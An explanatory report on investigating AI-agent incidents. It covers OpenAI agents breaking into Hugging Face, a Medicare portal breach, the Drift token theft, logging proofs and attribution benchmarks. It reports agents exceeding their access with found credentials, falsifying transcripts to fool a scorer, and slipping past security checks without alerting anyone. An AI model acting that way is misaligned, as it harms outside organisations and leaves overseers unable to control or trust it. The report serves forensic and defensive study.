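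An agent that joined because of a message resembles a hijacked agent, except that the message came from another agent in the same company's tests, not an outsider. OpenAI lists such messages among the causes of the incident, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to the board, but it doesn't explain why those agents cheated instead of giving up.

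The agents' software and instructions also had a large effect on their behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut the rate by more than 99%. This supports the view that better instructions and safeguards would have prevented much of the harm. It doesn't show that the agents misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, since they often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. Some also questioned whether it was ethical, though such doubts rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did so.

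The agents' behaviour was misalignment rather than a mistake, if the test is whether a model knew that it was violating its user's intent. OpenAI also calls it misaligned. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face as an end in itself.

### No known plan to blame an outsider

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. Whenever agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They misunderstood how the scoring worked, because the scorer OpenAI used did not read transcripts.

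OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. It also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contained the falsified entries. Both can be true only if the transcripts and those logs are separate records. An outside investigator would want to know which record is more reliable before using either to clear or blame an agent.

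The evidence about motive has limits because both reports depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, and AI analysts did much of the searching. Wijk and colleagues did find a few attempts to make harmful submissions to Hugging Face look innocent, and found that agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks. Companies use such checks to alert their staff, so an agent that avoids them may keep staff unaware of its actions even if it was thinking only about the checks.

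Neither report describes a plan to make the intrusion look like somebody else's work. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users because they had found them online and the credentials worked. They used the sandbox at Modal because it gave them freer internet access. As a result, an investigator at Hugging Face saw the accounts of real users and a machine rented by an uninvolved customer. A hastier investigator might have blamed the users, the customer or Modal, though Modal has confirmed that nobody compromised its underlying platform.

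The companies' first guesses were reasonable, but they also helped keep the cause of a real break-in hidden for days while OpenAI went on running the tests. Hugging Face looked for a person who was misusing a model, OpenAI asked whether it was itself a victim, and some of OpenAI's responders had treated the earlier warnings as incidents within a hacking test.

A wrong attribution could have had serious consequences. Schneier writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis". Between Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and the match on 20 July, neither company had published anything that ruled out a foreign attacker.

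The match depended on files that the agents had left in a stranger's account. Agents trying to blame an outsider would have had a reason to delete those files, and OpenAI might then have had only an alert about its own package server.

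## Break-ins through suppliers and evidence held by several companies

Many companies buy an agent as a service instead of running it themselves. The supplier holds a credential for each customer so that its software can sign in to that customer's systems. Someone who breaks into the supplier can use those credentials, and the customers' logs will record the intruder's activity under the agent's name. A customer that finds strange activity under that name therefore has to consider a break-in at the supplier, whose systems it can't inspect.

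### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells sales software that includes Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Its customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they also stole refresh tokens. A program can use a refresh token to get new access tokens, so the thieves could keep their access after the old ones expired.

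The thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. CyberInsider describes structured queries that exported records of users, accounts, support cases and sales opportunities, which they searched for passwords and for keys to other services. Salesforce received valid tokens and ran queries that those tokens allowed. The thieves did not exploit a flaw in its core platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

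A customer who read its Salesforce logs on 19 August would have seen that the connection for its chat agent, Drift, had been exporting customer records. A bug in Drift or a deliberate change by Salesloft could have caused that. Salesloft's notice the next day left the cause unclear. It reported a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect the product to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens, but as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, it did not indicate that anyone had stolen them. Google warned of the thefts on 26 August. It then found that the thieves had also targeted Drift's connections to other services, and Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports Google's advice to treat those tokens as compromised too.

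The tokens were genuine, so checking them couldn't distinguish the intruder from Drift. The bulk exports over ten days were more informative, because a website chat agent would normally read or add only a few records as visitors talk to it. The intruder also deleted query jobs, according to a summary of Google's advisory in thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, but the logs survived. The deletions are weaker evidence than they may seem, since some legitimate programs delete finished jobs to save space.

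The best evidence came from Salesloft and Google, and a customer working alone didn't have it. Salesloft could confirm that somebody had broken in and taken the tokens, and Google could see the same pattern at many companies in the same ten days.

### An agent or a thief with its token

The Drift case involved a thief. Suppose instead that Ana's company buys its support agent as a service, and the customer database has logged `support-agent` exporting thousands of records on seven of the last ten nights. Either the agent exported them or someone else used its token.

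Some clues that would once have pointed to a thief could now also point to an AI agent. One is a search for passwords, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face collected and used other people's credentials. Another is simultaneous incidents at many customers, because a supplier that updates its agent may change it for all of them on the same day.

The investigator learns more by finding out where the request came from. If the agent made it, the model must have produced the export call, and the supplier's software must have sent it. A thief working from another machine with a copied token would bypass both. But a thief could also take control of the supplier's software, which is harder to recognise:

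| Evidence | The agent made the export | A thief used a copied token | A thief controlled the supplier's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output containing the export call | Present | Absent | Present only if the thief worked through the agent |
| Network address of the request | The supplier's | Usually unfamiliar | The supplier's |
| After the supplier cancels the token and issues a new one | Exports may resume | Exports stop | Exports may resume |

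Replacing the token is a precaution that also helps test whether the agent or a thief exported the records. Suppose the agent keeps running with a new token and five nights pass without an export. If the agent were responsible and still exported records on 70% of nights, each independent of the others, the chance of five quiet nights would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a thief had lost access, quiet nights would be almost certain. Five quiet nights would therefore be about 400 times as likely if a thief were responsible. That ratio is too high if the supplier repaired the agent that week, or if the agent could tell it was being watched. For safety, the company could limit the new token to a copy of the database filled with invented customers, although that would give an agent more reason to suspect a test.

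A matching model output shows that the agent produced the call, but not why. A thief inside the supplier might have hijacked the agent by adding a line to its standing instructions. To check, the investigator would need the history of changes to those instructions, including who made them, and only the supplier is likely to have it.

### Who holds which records

Sardianos and colleagues expect the evidence in a realistic incident to be split among four companies. If Ana's employer rented its agent, the split might be:

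| Company | Records it could hold | What those records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs and the model version | Whether the software carried out a call |
| Agent software maker | Standing instructions and changes to them, tool calls, and staff access to stored tokens | Whether the database made the change as requested |
| Tool supplier, here the database company | Each request, the token and network address behind it, and the records read or changed | Whether a model or a person composed the request |
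| Operator, here Ana's employer | Employees' sign-ins and requests, approvals, and the permissions it granted | What happened inside the suppliers' systems |

How long each company keeps these records depends on its settings and contracts. A model provider may delete prompts after a short time, or store none if the customer prefers.

Investigators have more trouble combining the companies' records when the records have no shared label. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in auditing, according to Sardianos and colleagues. A2A, a standard for messages between agents, has only an identifier for linking related messages. A run ID from the agent software maker would help only if the model provider and the database company also received it. Otherwise the investigator has to match entries by time and content, which is difficult when a popular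 agent makes thousands of similar calls a minute.

The operator is usually the customer of at least two of these companies, so it can ask for access to their logs before anything goes wrong. A useful contract would specify how long the supplier keeps tool-call logs, how quickly it hands over the customer's own entries, and when it must report a suspected theft of tokens. A boiler company has little power to change a large supplier's standard terms, but it can read those terms before choosing a supplier.

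### Proving that a log entry is genuine

Suppliers have good reasons not to hand over whole logs, because these contain other customers' data and details of how the product works. In HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, each organisation continuously publishes hashes of its log but discloses the contents only under legal process. The organisation can then disclose one entry and prove that it belonged to a batch whose hash was published earlier.

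The proof relies on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. For a batch of four entries, A to D, the supplier would compute:

```
entries    a = H(A)    b = H(B)    c = H(C)    d = H(D)
pairs      ab = H(a, b)            cd = H(c, d)
root       r = H(ab, cd)
```

Suppose that the supplier publishes *r* at 14:05, and that entry C records the agent's call at 14:02. Three weeks later, the supplier gives the investigator entry C and the two hashes *d* and *ab*. The investigator then:

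1. hashes C to get *c*;
2. combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*;
3. combines *ab* with *cd*, and compares the result with the published *r*.

If they match, the supplier had entry C in exactly that form at 14:05. The investigator has not seen the text of the other three entries. The proof stays short even in a large log, because proving one entry among a million takes only about 20 extra hashes. The supplier should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can use *d* to test guesses about entry D.

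Hashes also take little storage, so a company can keep them for years after deleting the text. Sardianos and colleagues think this is important because intruders can go unnoticed for a long time and lawsuits take even longer. In the Drift case, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost its entries from early March 2025 in early September, soon after Google's warning. If it had kept the hashes, an investigator could still use them to check a copy that somebody else had saved.

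As with any published hash, the proof doesn't show that the entry is true. The supplier could also disclose entry C and withhold a more awkward entry B, unless it numbers each customer's entries. Disclosure under legal process is slow and expensive, and no one will go to court over something as minor as Mr Okafor's email address. A contract that entitles customers to their own entries would be much more useful to a small company.

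Sardianos and colleagues say this arrangement only partly answers the objection about trade secrets. People accused on evidence from a proprietary system often can't inspect that system, and proof that an entry is authentic doesn't help them find out whether the software that wrote it was working properly.

### Why naming a culprit needs independent records

Suppose the database company's log shows a change by `support-agent` at 14:02, but the agent supplier's log shows no such call. The supplier concludes that someone stole the agent's token. It may be right, but it is relying on its own log to clear its own agent. HANSARD guards against this by requiring recorders in different organisations to agree before a responsible party is named.

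The benefit depends on how independent the records are. Suppose each log is wrong on the crucial point in one case out of 20. If the errors are independent, both logs are wrong in only one case out of 400. If the second log is a copy of the first, both are wrong in one case out of 20, and the second adds nothing. Copies can be hard to spot, because an operator's dashboard may just display the supplier's log. A company that makes both the model and the agent software also controls two of the four sets of records, so those two may not be independent.

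Records can also miss the same thing even when they are independent and nobody has falsified them. If a thief used a copied token, the database and a gateway in front of it would both record `support-agent`. The investigator therefore needs at least one record that would look different if the agent was innocent, such as the model provider's log.

Requiring independent records before naming a culprit need not delay a warning to customers. Google tracks the Drift thieves only under the label UNC6395, and Krebs on Security described them as unidentified. Customers could still cancel their tokens once they knew of the theft, without knowing who was responsible. Salesloft could have warned them on 20 August if it already suspected a theft.

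### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the answer, it got into a non-public part of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records.

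Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the breach only when OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out most of the timeline from emails tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
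| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and informs the national cyber security authorities |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It found out after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation first so it could give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

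The extra time did not make the notice accurate. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later public statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords. An early report would probably have contained mistakes too, but OpenAI could have corrected them weeks sooner.

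The Australian government was also slow to respond. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for recognising a novel incident like this one. If Services Australia had found the intrusion itself in July, it would probably have looked for a hacker who wanted health data. OpenAI's records held the question about skin medicines, which explains what the agent was doing there.

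In another case from the same review, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health agency. OpenAI could not determine how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own access policies. A developer can use its logs to establish what an agent did, but sometimes only the affected organisation can say whether the action was allowed.

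PM&C called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, including for misaligned behaviour. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. Accepting them did not create a duty to report or set a starting date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

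OpenAI supports mandatory reporting of breaches. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as telling a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". But a company can report only what it has found, and Anthropic discovered one of its own hacking incidents months after it happened in January 2026. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers a breach could have removed most of OpenAI's 29 days of silence, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless the law also required developers to search their agents' records promptly.

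### Official practices for developers

In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are grouped into five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. One of the response practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence.

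The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean any highly capable AI system. Their guidance mainly concerns long tasks with little human supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) adds that the guidance applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, a description that fits the model that broke into the Medicare site. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents.

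Some of the preparatory steps would directly help an investigator. The agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which would give the developer a record from outside the agent. They also recommend partnerships with independent auditors, drills that include reporting, and a channel for affected outsiders to contact the developer.

A reporting channel is useful only to a victim who knows which developer to contact. The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. When an agent breaks into another company, the developer has a control incident and the victim has a cybersecurity incident, and both companies may be unaware that these are the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to match their incidents. If developers and victims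 reported to the same government office, its staff could compare dates, network addresses and stolen credentials. This would work only if both sides had kept those details and one of them had noticed something.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The objection is fair in that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that run agents, and voluntary guidance gives a victim no right to see a developer's logs. A hospital with an intruder in its systems would need to know quickly which accounts to close, whether the intruder was an agent and, if so, whether it was still running. The practice of coordinating with affected parties covers these needs in principle, but a victim can't enforce it.

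### European duties and a withdrawn law

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires automatic logging, Article 26(6) requires companies that use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's duties for high-risk systems in general were postponed in 2026, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even after those dates, an agent that only updates contact details would probably not count as high-risk.

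Sardianos and colleagues object that these duties assume that an operator controls its own logs, whereas agents from several organisations may have acted together and no one may hold the whole record. The 2024 text of Article 26(6) covers only logs under the user company's control. If Ana's employer rented a high-risk agent, the company could comply fully and still have no record of what the supplier's software had sent to the model.

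Under the 2024 text of Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An attribution gap could delay the report, since a provider that can't tell its agent from a thief might argue that it has found no likely link. But the report is generally due within 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or sooner in some severe cases, and the first report can be incomplete. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, although the European rule did not apply there and the Medicare breach might not have been serious enough to trigger it.

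The proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed the attribution gap more directly for people who suffer harm. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation, so in certain circumstances a court would have assumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. A company with poor logs would have risked losing because it couldn't disprove the link, which would have given it a financial reason to keep better logs. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and without such a presumption, an unclear record is more likely to harm the claimant.

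A presumption would also produce some wrong results, because a company whose agent was innocent might be unable to prove it. Those errors may be acceptable in deciding who pays, since the company, not the victim, chose what to record. But a presumption is a poor basis for telling the public that a particular agent was misaligned, or for accusing a supplier of hiding a theft. The independent records that Sardianos and colleagues demand are a better standard for such claims.

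### The case for outside investigators

Soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on AI companies to systematically track such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of those agents had tried to hide what they did.

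METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Investigators should then look for the cause in training, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

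With this access, the investigators who later spent six days at OpenAI could have used replay to test their account of the agents' motives. But METR's list focuses mainly on the developer. To investigate an incident like the theft of Drift's tokens, an outside team would also need logs from the supplier and its customers, which a developer cannot provide access to.

Secrecy is the most serious objection. Training data and unreleased models are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and transcripts of a hacking incident may contain working attacks and other companies' passwords. A thief could steal this material from any outsider who has a copy. Letting investigators work at the developer's offices reduces that risk, but if the developer can also redact their report, it may remove something embarrassing. Publishing hashes of the transcripts before the investigation would help a little,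 because investigators could then verify that nobody had since altered the copies they received, without making the transcripts public.

Thorough investigations also take a lot of time and resources. METR acknowledges that one could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Sardianos and colleagues leave open how an investigator should divide a limited budget among possible replays. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be a natural choice to do some of this work. Developers would have to keep old models available to run, store complete transcripts and release staff for interviews, often while the same engineers were trying to repair the damage.

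## Testing whether investigators name the right actor

After a real incident, there is often no way to check whether the investigators were right. Ana's employer may never learn why its agent entered the wrong address, so nobody can use Mr Okafor's case to judge how good the employer's investigators are. The organisers of a staged incident know the cause, so they can check what the investigators conclude. In security, a red team is a group of colleagues who play the adversary in an exercise. The red team usually tests a company's defences, but it can also test the investigation that follows.

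### Staging incidents with known causes

The organisers fill a copy of the company's systems with invented customers, then cause the same visible harm, such as a wrong email address in a customer's record, in different ways. For a fault, they put a bug in the update tool. For a hijacked agent, they plant an instruction in a customer's message. For a stolen key, a tester uses a copy of the agent's key to change the record directly.

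A misaligned agent is harder to stage. If the organisers tell the agent to divert complainers' email, it is only following instructions, and those instructions will appear in the prompt log. They could use a model trained to have a hidden aim, like those in AuditBench, but few companies could train one. It would be easier to have a person choose the agent's actions and write its reasoning, though investigators might recognise the style.

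The organisers write down the cause and the expected answer before the test starts. They then give the investigators only the records the company would still have by the time somebody noticed the harm.

Some exercises should be impossible to solve from the available records. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of incidents with identical visible records but errors that began in different places. The only justified answer to either incident is "cannot tell", so a team that names one origin is guessing, even if it is right.

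Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a good model for the pacing. It is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which a facilitator reads out events and a team decides what to do. A support agent at an invented booking company has changed reservations for hotels that never asked for changes. The clues arrive in stages:

| Minutes | Clue | Explanation it suggests |
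|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 214 changes carry the number of one ticket, which asks for changes to "the other properties in my group" | The customer's message misled the agent |
| 20 | If a request omits the customer number, the company's software returns every customer's records | A fault |
| 45 | The model's supplier announced an update the evening before | A fault at the supplier |
| 60 | Somebody used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address before the ticket existed | A stolen key |
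| 75 | A departed contractor's account created a second credential with the same name | A former insider, or someone using that account |

Each clue could persuade a tired team to stop investigating. The supplier's update is especially tempting because it arrives when the hotels want an explanation, and it makes the problem someone else's fault. But the exercise is a no-fault discussion, and its rubric mainly covers how the team worked, such as whether it preserved logs before changing anything. To test attribution, the organisers would have to decide the true cause in advance and ask the team after each clue how probable it considers each possible cause.

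### Scoring the answers

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Correct actor | Share of answerable exercises in which the team named whoever or whatever made the change |
| Correct origin | Share of answerable exercises in which the team found what led to the change |
| False accusations | Share of all exercises in which the team accused a person or agent of deliberate harm it did not do |
| Justified "cannot tell" | Share of unanswerable exercises in which the team gave that answer, reported beside the share of answerable ones in which it gave up needlessly |
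| Calibration | Whether explanations that the team rated 80% likely were true about 80% of the time |
| Time taken | Hours to the first protective step, and hours to the final answer |

Actor and origin need separate scores because a hijacked agent is the actor, but the outsider's message is the origin.

The scoring also has to penalise a team that blames everybody. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark for identifying which agents in a group were at fault. On a score that gives partial credit, labelling every agent faulty earned 49.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 earned 50.0%. When credit required naming the exact set of faulty agents, the scores were 1.5% and 20.7%.

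It takes many exercises to check calibration directly, but the Brier score rewards well-calibrated probabilities in each one. It adds up the squared differences between the team's probabilities and the truth, counting the true explanation as 1 and the others as 0. Suppose that at minute 45 a team gives 70% to a fault, 20% to a hijacked agent and 5% each to a stolen key and a misaligned agent. If the cause was a stolen key, the score is:

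0.7² + 0.2² + 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 1.44

Lower scores are better. A team that gave each explanation a 25% probability would have scored 0.75, and a team that was confident in a wrong explanation would have scored worse.

### Thirty exercises at Ana's company

Suppose the company stages 30 incidents, six for each of the four causes and six with no justifiable answer. These results are invented:

| Staged cause | Right actor | Right origin | False accusation | "Cannot tell" |
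|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hijacked agent | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stolen key | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's own aims | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No justifiable answer | n/a | n/a | 0 | 4 |

The team named the right actor in 22 of the 24 answerable exercises and the right origin in 16. It accused the agent of pursuing its own aims when the cause was a bug, and accused an employee when the cause was a stolen key. In three of the six exercises with a misaligned agent, it identified the agent but called the change an honest mistake, which an overall average would not show.

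The organisers staged as many misaligned agents as faults because they would otherwise see too few misaligned agents to learn anything. In the breakdown of real incidents used earlier, 80% are faults and 1% come from misaligned agents. If the team kept the same rates over 1,000 real incidents, it would catch about 3 of the 10 misaligned agents, but would also accuse the agent in about 133 of the 800 faults. Only about one accusation in 40 would be right. However, the false accusation rate is based on one error in six exercises, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%.

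Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a better team makes no wrong attribution in 30 exercises. If its true error rate is *p* and the exercises are independent, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A team that is wrong 9.5% of the time would still complete 30 exercises without an error about once in 20 attempts. To lower this upper limit on the error rate to 5%, the company would need 59 exercises without an error, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Counting only the six exercises that involved a misaligned agent, the limit is 39%.

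Few companies could test their staff on 299 investigations, but AI investigators are much cheaper to test. Zhu and Pu tested five models on more than 50,000 cases and estimate that repeating the work would cost about $2,400.

### Removing one record at a time

To find out which record matters most, the organisers can give one team the full records and a comparable team the same incident without, say, the tool-call log. The same team can't do both, because it would remember the answer. If the second team finds fewer origins, the difference shows how much the log helps. Ideally, the second team answers "cannot tell" for the origins it misses, rather than accusing the wrong actor.

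Zhu and Pu ran this test on AI models, using artificial workflows. One of nine components chose a reference to the wrong record, a later step followed the reference, and a final check showed that the wrong record had changed. The models had to find the step where the wrong choice was made:

| Record removed | Correct origin, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% to 100% |
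| What each component chose | 0% for all five |
| What each reference pointed to | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Links between steps | 56.2% to 100% |
| Tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
| Expected and actual final values | 39.6% to 99.3% |
| Error messages and status | 41.0% to 100% |

The zeros result partly from the design. Without the choices, the two incidents in each pair look identical, so a consistent answer could be right at most half the time. The models did worse because 98.1% of their answers blamed the later step that followed the wrong reference. At Ana's company, this would mean blaming the update tool for an address that the agent had chosen.

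Zhu and Pu also cut the records down to fields that matched OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still detected almost every failure, but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. A company with only such basic records would know that something had gone wrong but have almost no chance of tracing it to its origin.

The effect is smaller in failures that nobody staged. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such failures from three agent systems. With full records, an AI investigator named the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the text that each agent had read, the figures fell to 56% and 19%. If Ana's employer can keep only one more kind of record, it should probably keep the prompts and the model's output.

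The identical pairs also showed how often models named an origin when the records couldn't establish one. When the records were sparse, no model did. When the records were detailed but lacked the deciding fact, Claude Opus 5 named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. An instruction to rule out rival explanations before answering reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9% for Sol. But Sol then failed to name an origin in 34.0% of answerable cases, up from 24.3%. A detailed log that lacks the deciding entry may therefore mislead an AI investigator more than a sparse log would.

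*CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it can't isolate the cause. This prevents the company from retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

### How accurate automated attribution is

Research on automated attribution took shape with the Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer research questions. The investigator has to name the agent and step responsible for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

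Scores have risen a good deal since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called EMFA. It traces how an error spread through the record, then has a model judge which correction would have rescued the run. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models for the answer:

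| Source of the failures | Investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-built system, long records | Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Automatically generated systems, short records | Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |

The comparison is rough. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply test sets of 28 and 63 cases, about half of the benchmark, so one case in the smaller set changes a score by 3.6 points. EMFA also ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, and models newer than any in the table may do better. But even the best of these investigators picked the wrong step about half the time or more.

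Chen and colleagues let their investigator re-run episodes to check its suspicions, which raised its accuracy on the step only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. With and without re-runs, the investigator had the correct answer to the agents' task, which a company often won't have.

The answer keys in these benchmarks are human judgements. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling Who&When, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The rule for assigning responsibility also differs between benchmarks. Suppose a search agent sends a wrong address, and a checking agent whose job is to catch such errors lets it through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the search agent because its mistake came first, while Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent because the run could still have recovered until that agent missed the error. Organisers have to choose a rule before they stage a test.

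A convincing explanation can still be wrong about the cause. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests attribution for agents that work with images and text. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.7 for grounding its account in evidence but only 39.3 for locating the source of the error. A manager may trust a report's conclusion too much because its many references are accurate.

Tests on digital forensics also give mixed results. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk snapshots from ten compromised machines and alerts from a security product. The models reliably found problems that an alert had pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found and repaired every problem on any machine. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) offers a useful test design, with 229 questions about 25 incidents, plus 135 alert scenarios that include false alarms.

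Forensic tests often lack an answer that outsiders can check. *AMLBench* (2026) deals with this by using real cryptocurrency thefts, which leave a public record of every transfer. Investigating the Bybit theft took GPT-6 Astra 354 calls, compared with 40 for a theft from Cashio, so time and cost limits matter when comparing scores. These forensic tests concern intrusions and thefts, so a model could do well on them without ever considering the company's own agent as a suspect.

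For now, a person should make the final attribution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends letting software rank likely steps and find similar incidents, but keeping its proposal separate from the finding a person signs. Combining several automated readers does not by itself make the result reliable, because they may all miss the same thing, much as the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation at first missed the falsified transcripts.

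### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

The agents in these failure benchmarks are generally trying to do their jobs. Their runs visibly fail, and correcting a mistake would have made them succeed. A misaligned agent's run may not visibly fail. Ana received the reply she expected and the database accepted the address, so no error message prompted anyone to look. The harmful step may also be competent work towards the wrong aim rather than a mistake, and finding it doesn't explain why the agent took it.

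Average accuracy is also misleading when an actor can choose where to act. Suppose investigators find the origin of 90% of incidents in well-recorded systems and 30% in badly recorded ones. If one fault in ten happens in a badly recorded system, they find the origin of 84% of faults:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

If a misaligned agent acts only in badly recorded systems, investigators find the origin of just 30% of its incidents. An organiser who knows where the company's records are weak should therefore place the deliberate incidents in an exercise, while the faults can be placed at random. Knowledge of these weaknesses is sensitive, and the company should fix them after the exercise.

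### Staged cases that are too easy

Staged errors can leave clues that real ones don't. Xu and Gao studied Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark made by injecting one error into each run. For two of its agent systems, a simple classifier that used word counts from each step's reasoning separately found 95% to 100% of the errors. It couldn't compare steps to detect contradictions, so it must have relied on the style of the injected text.

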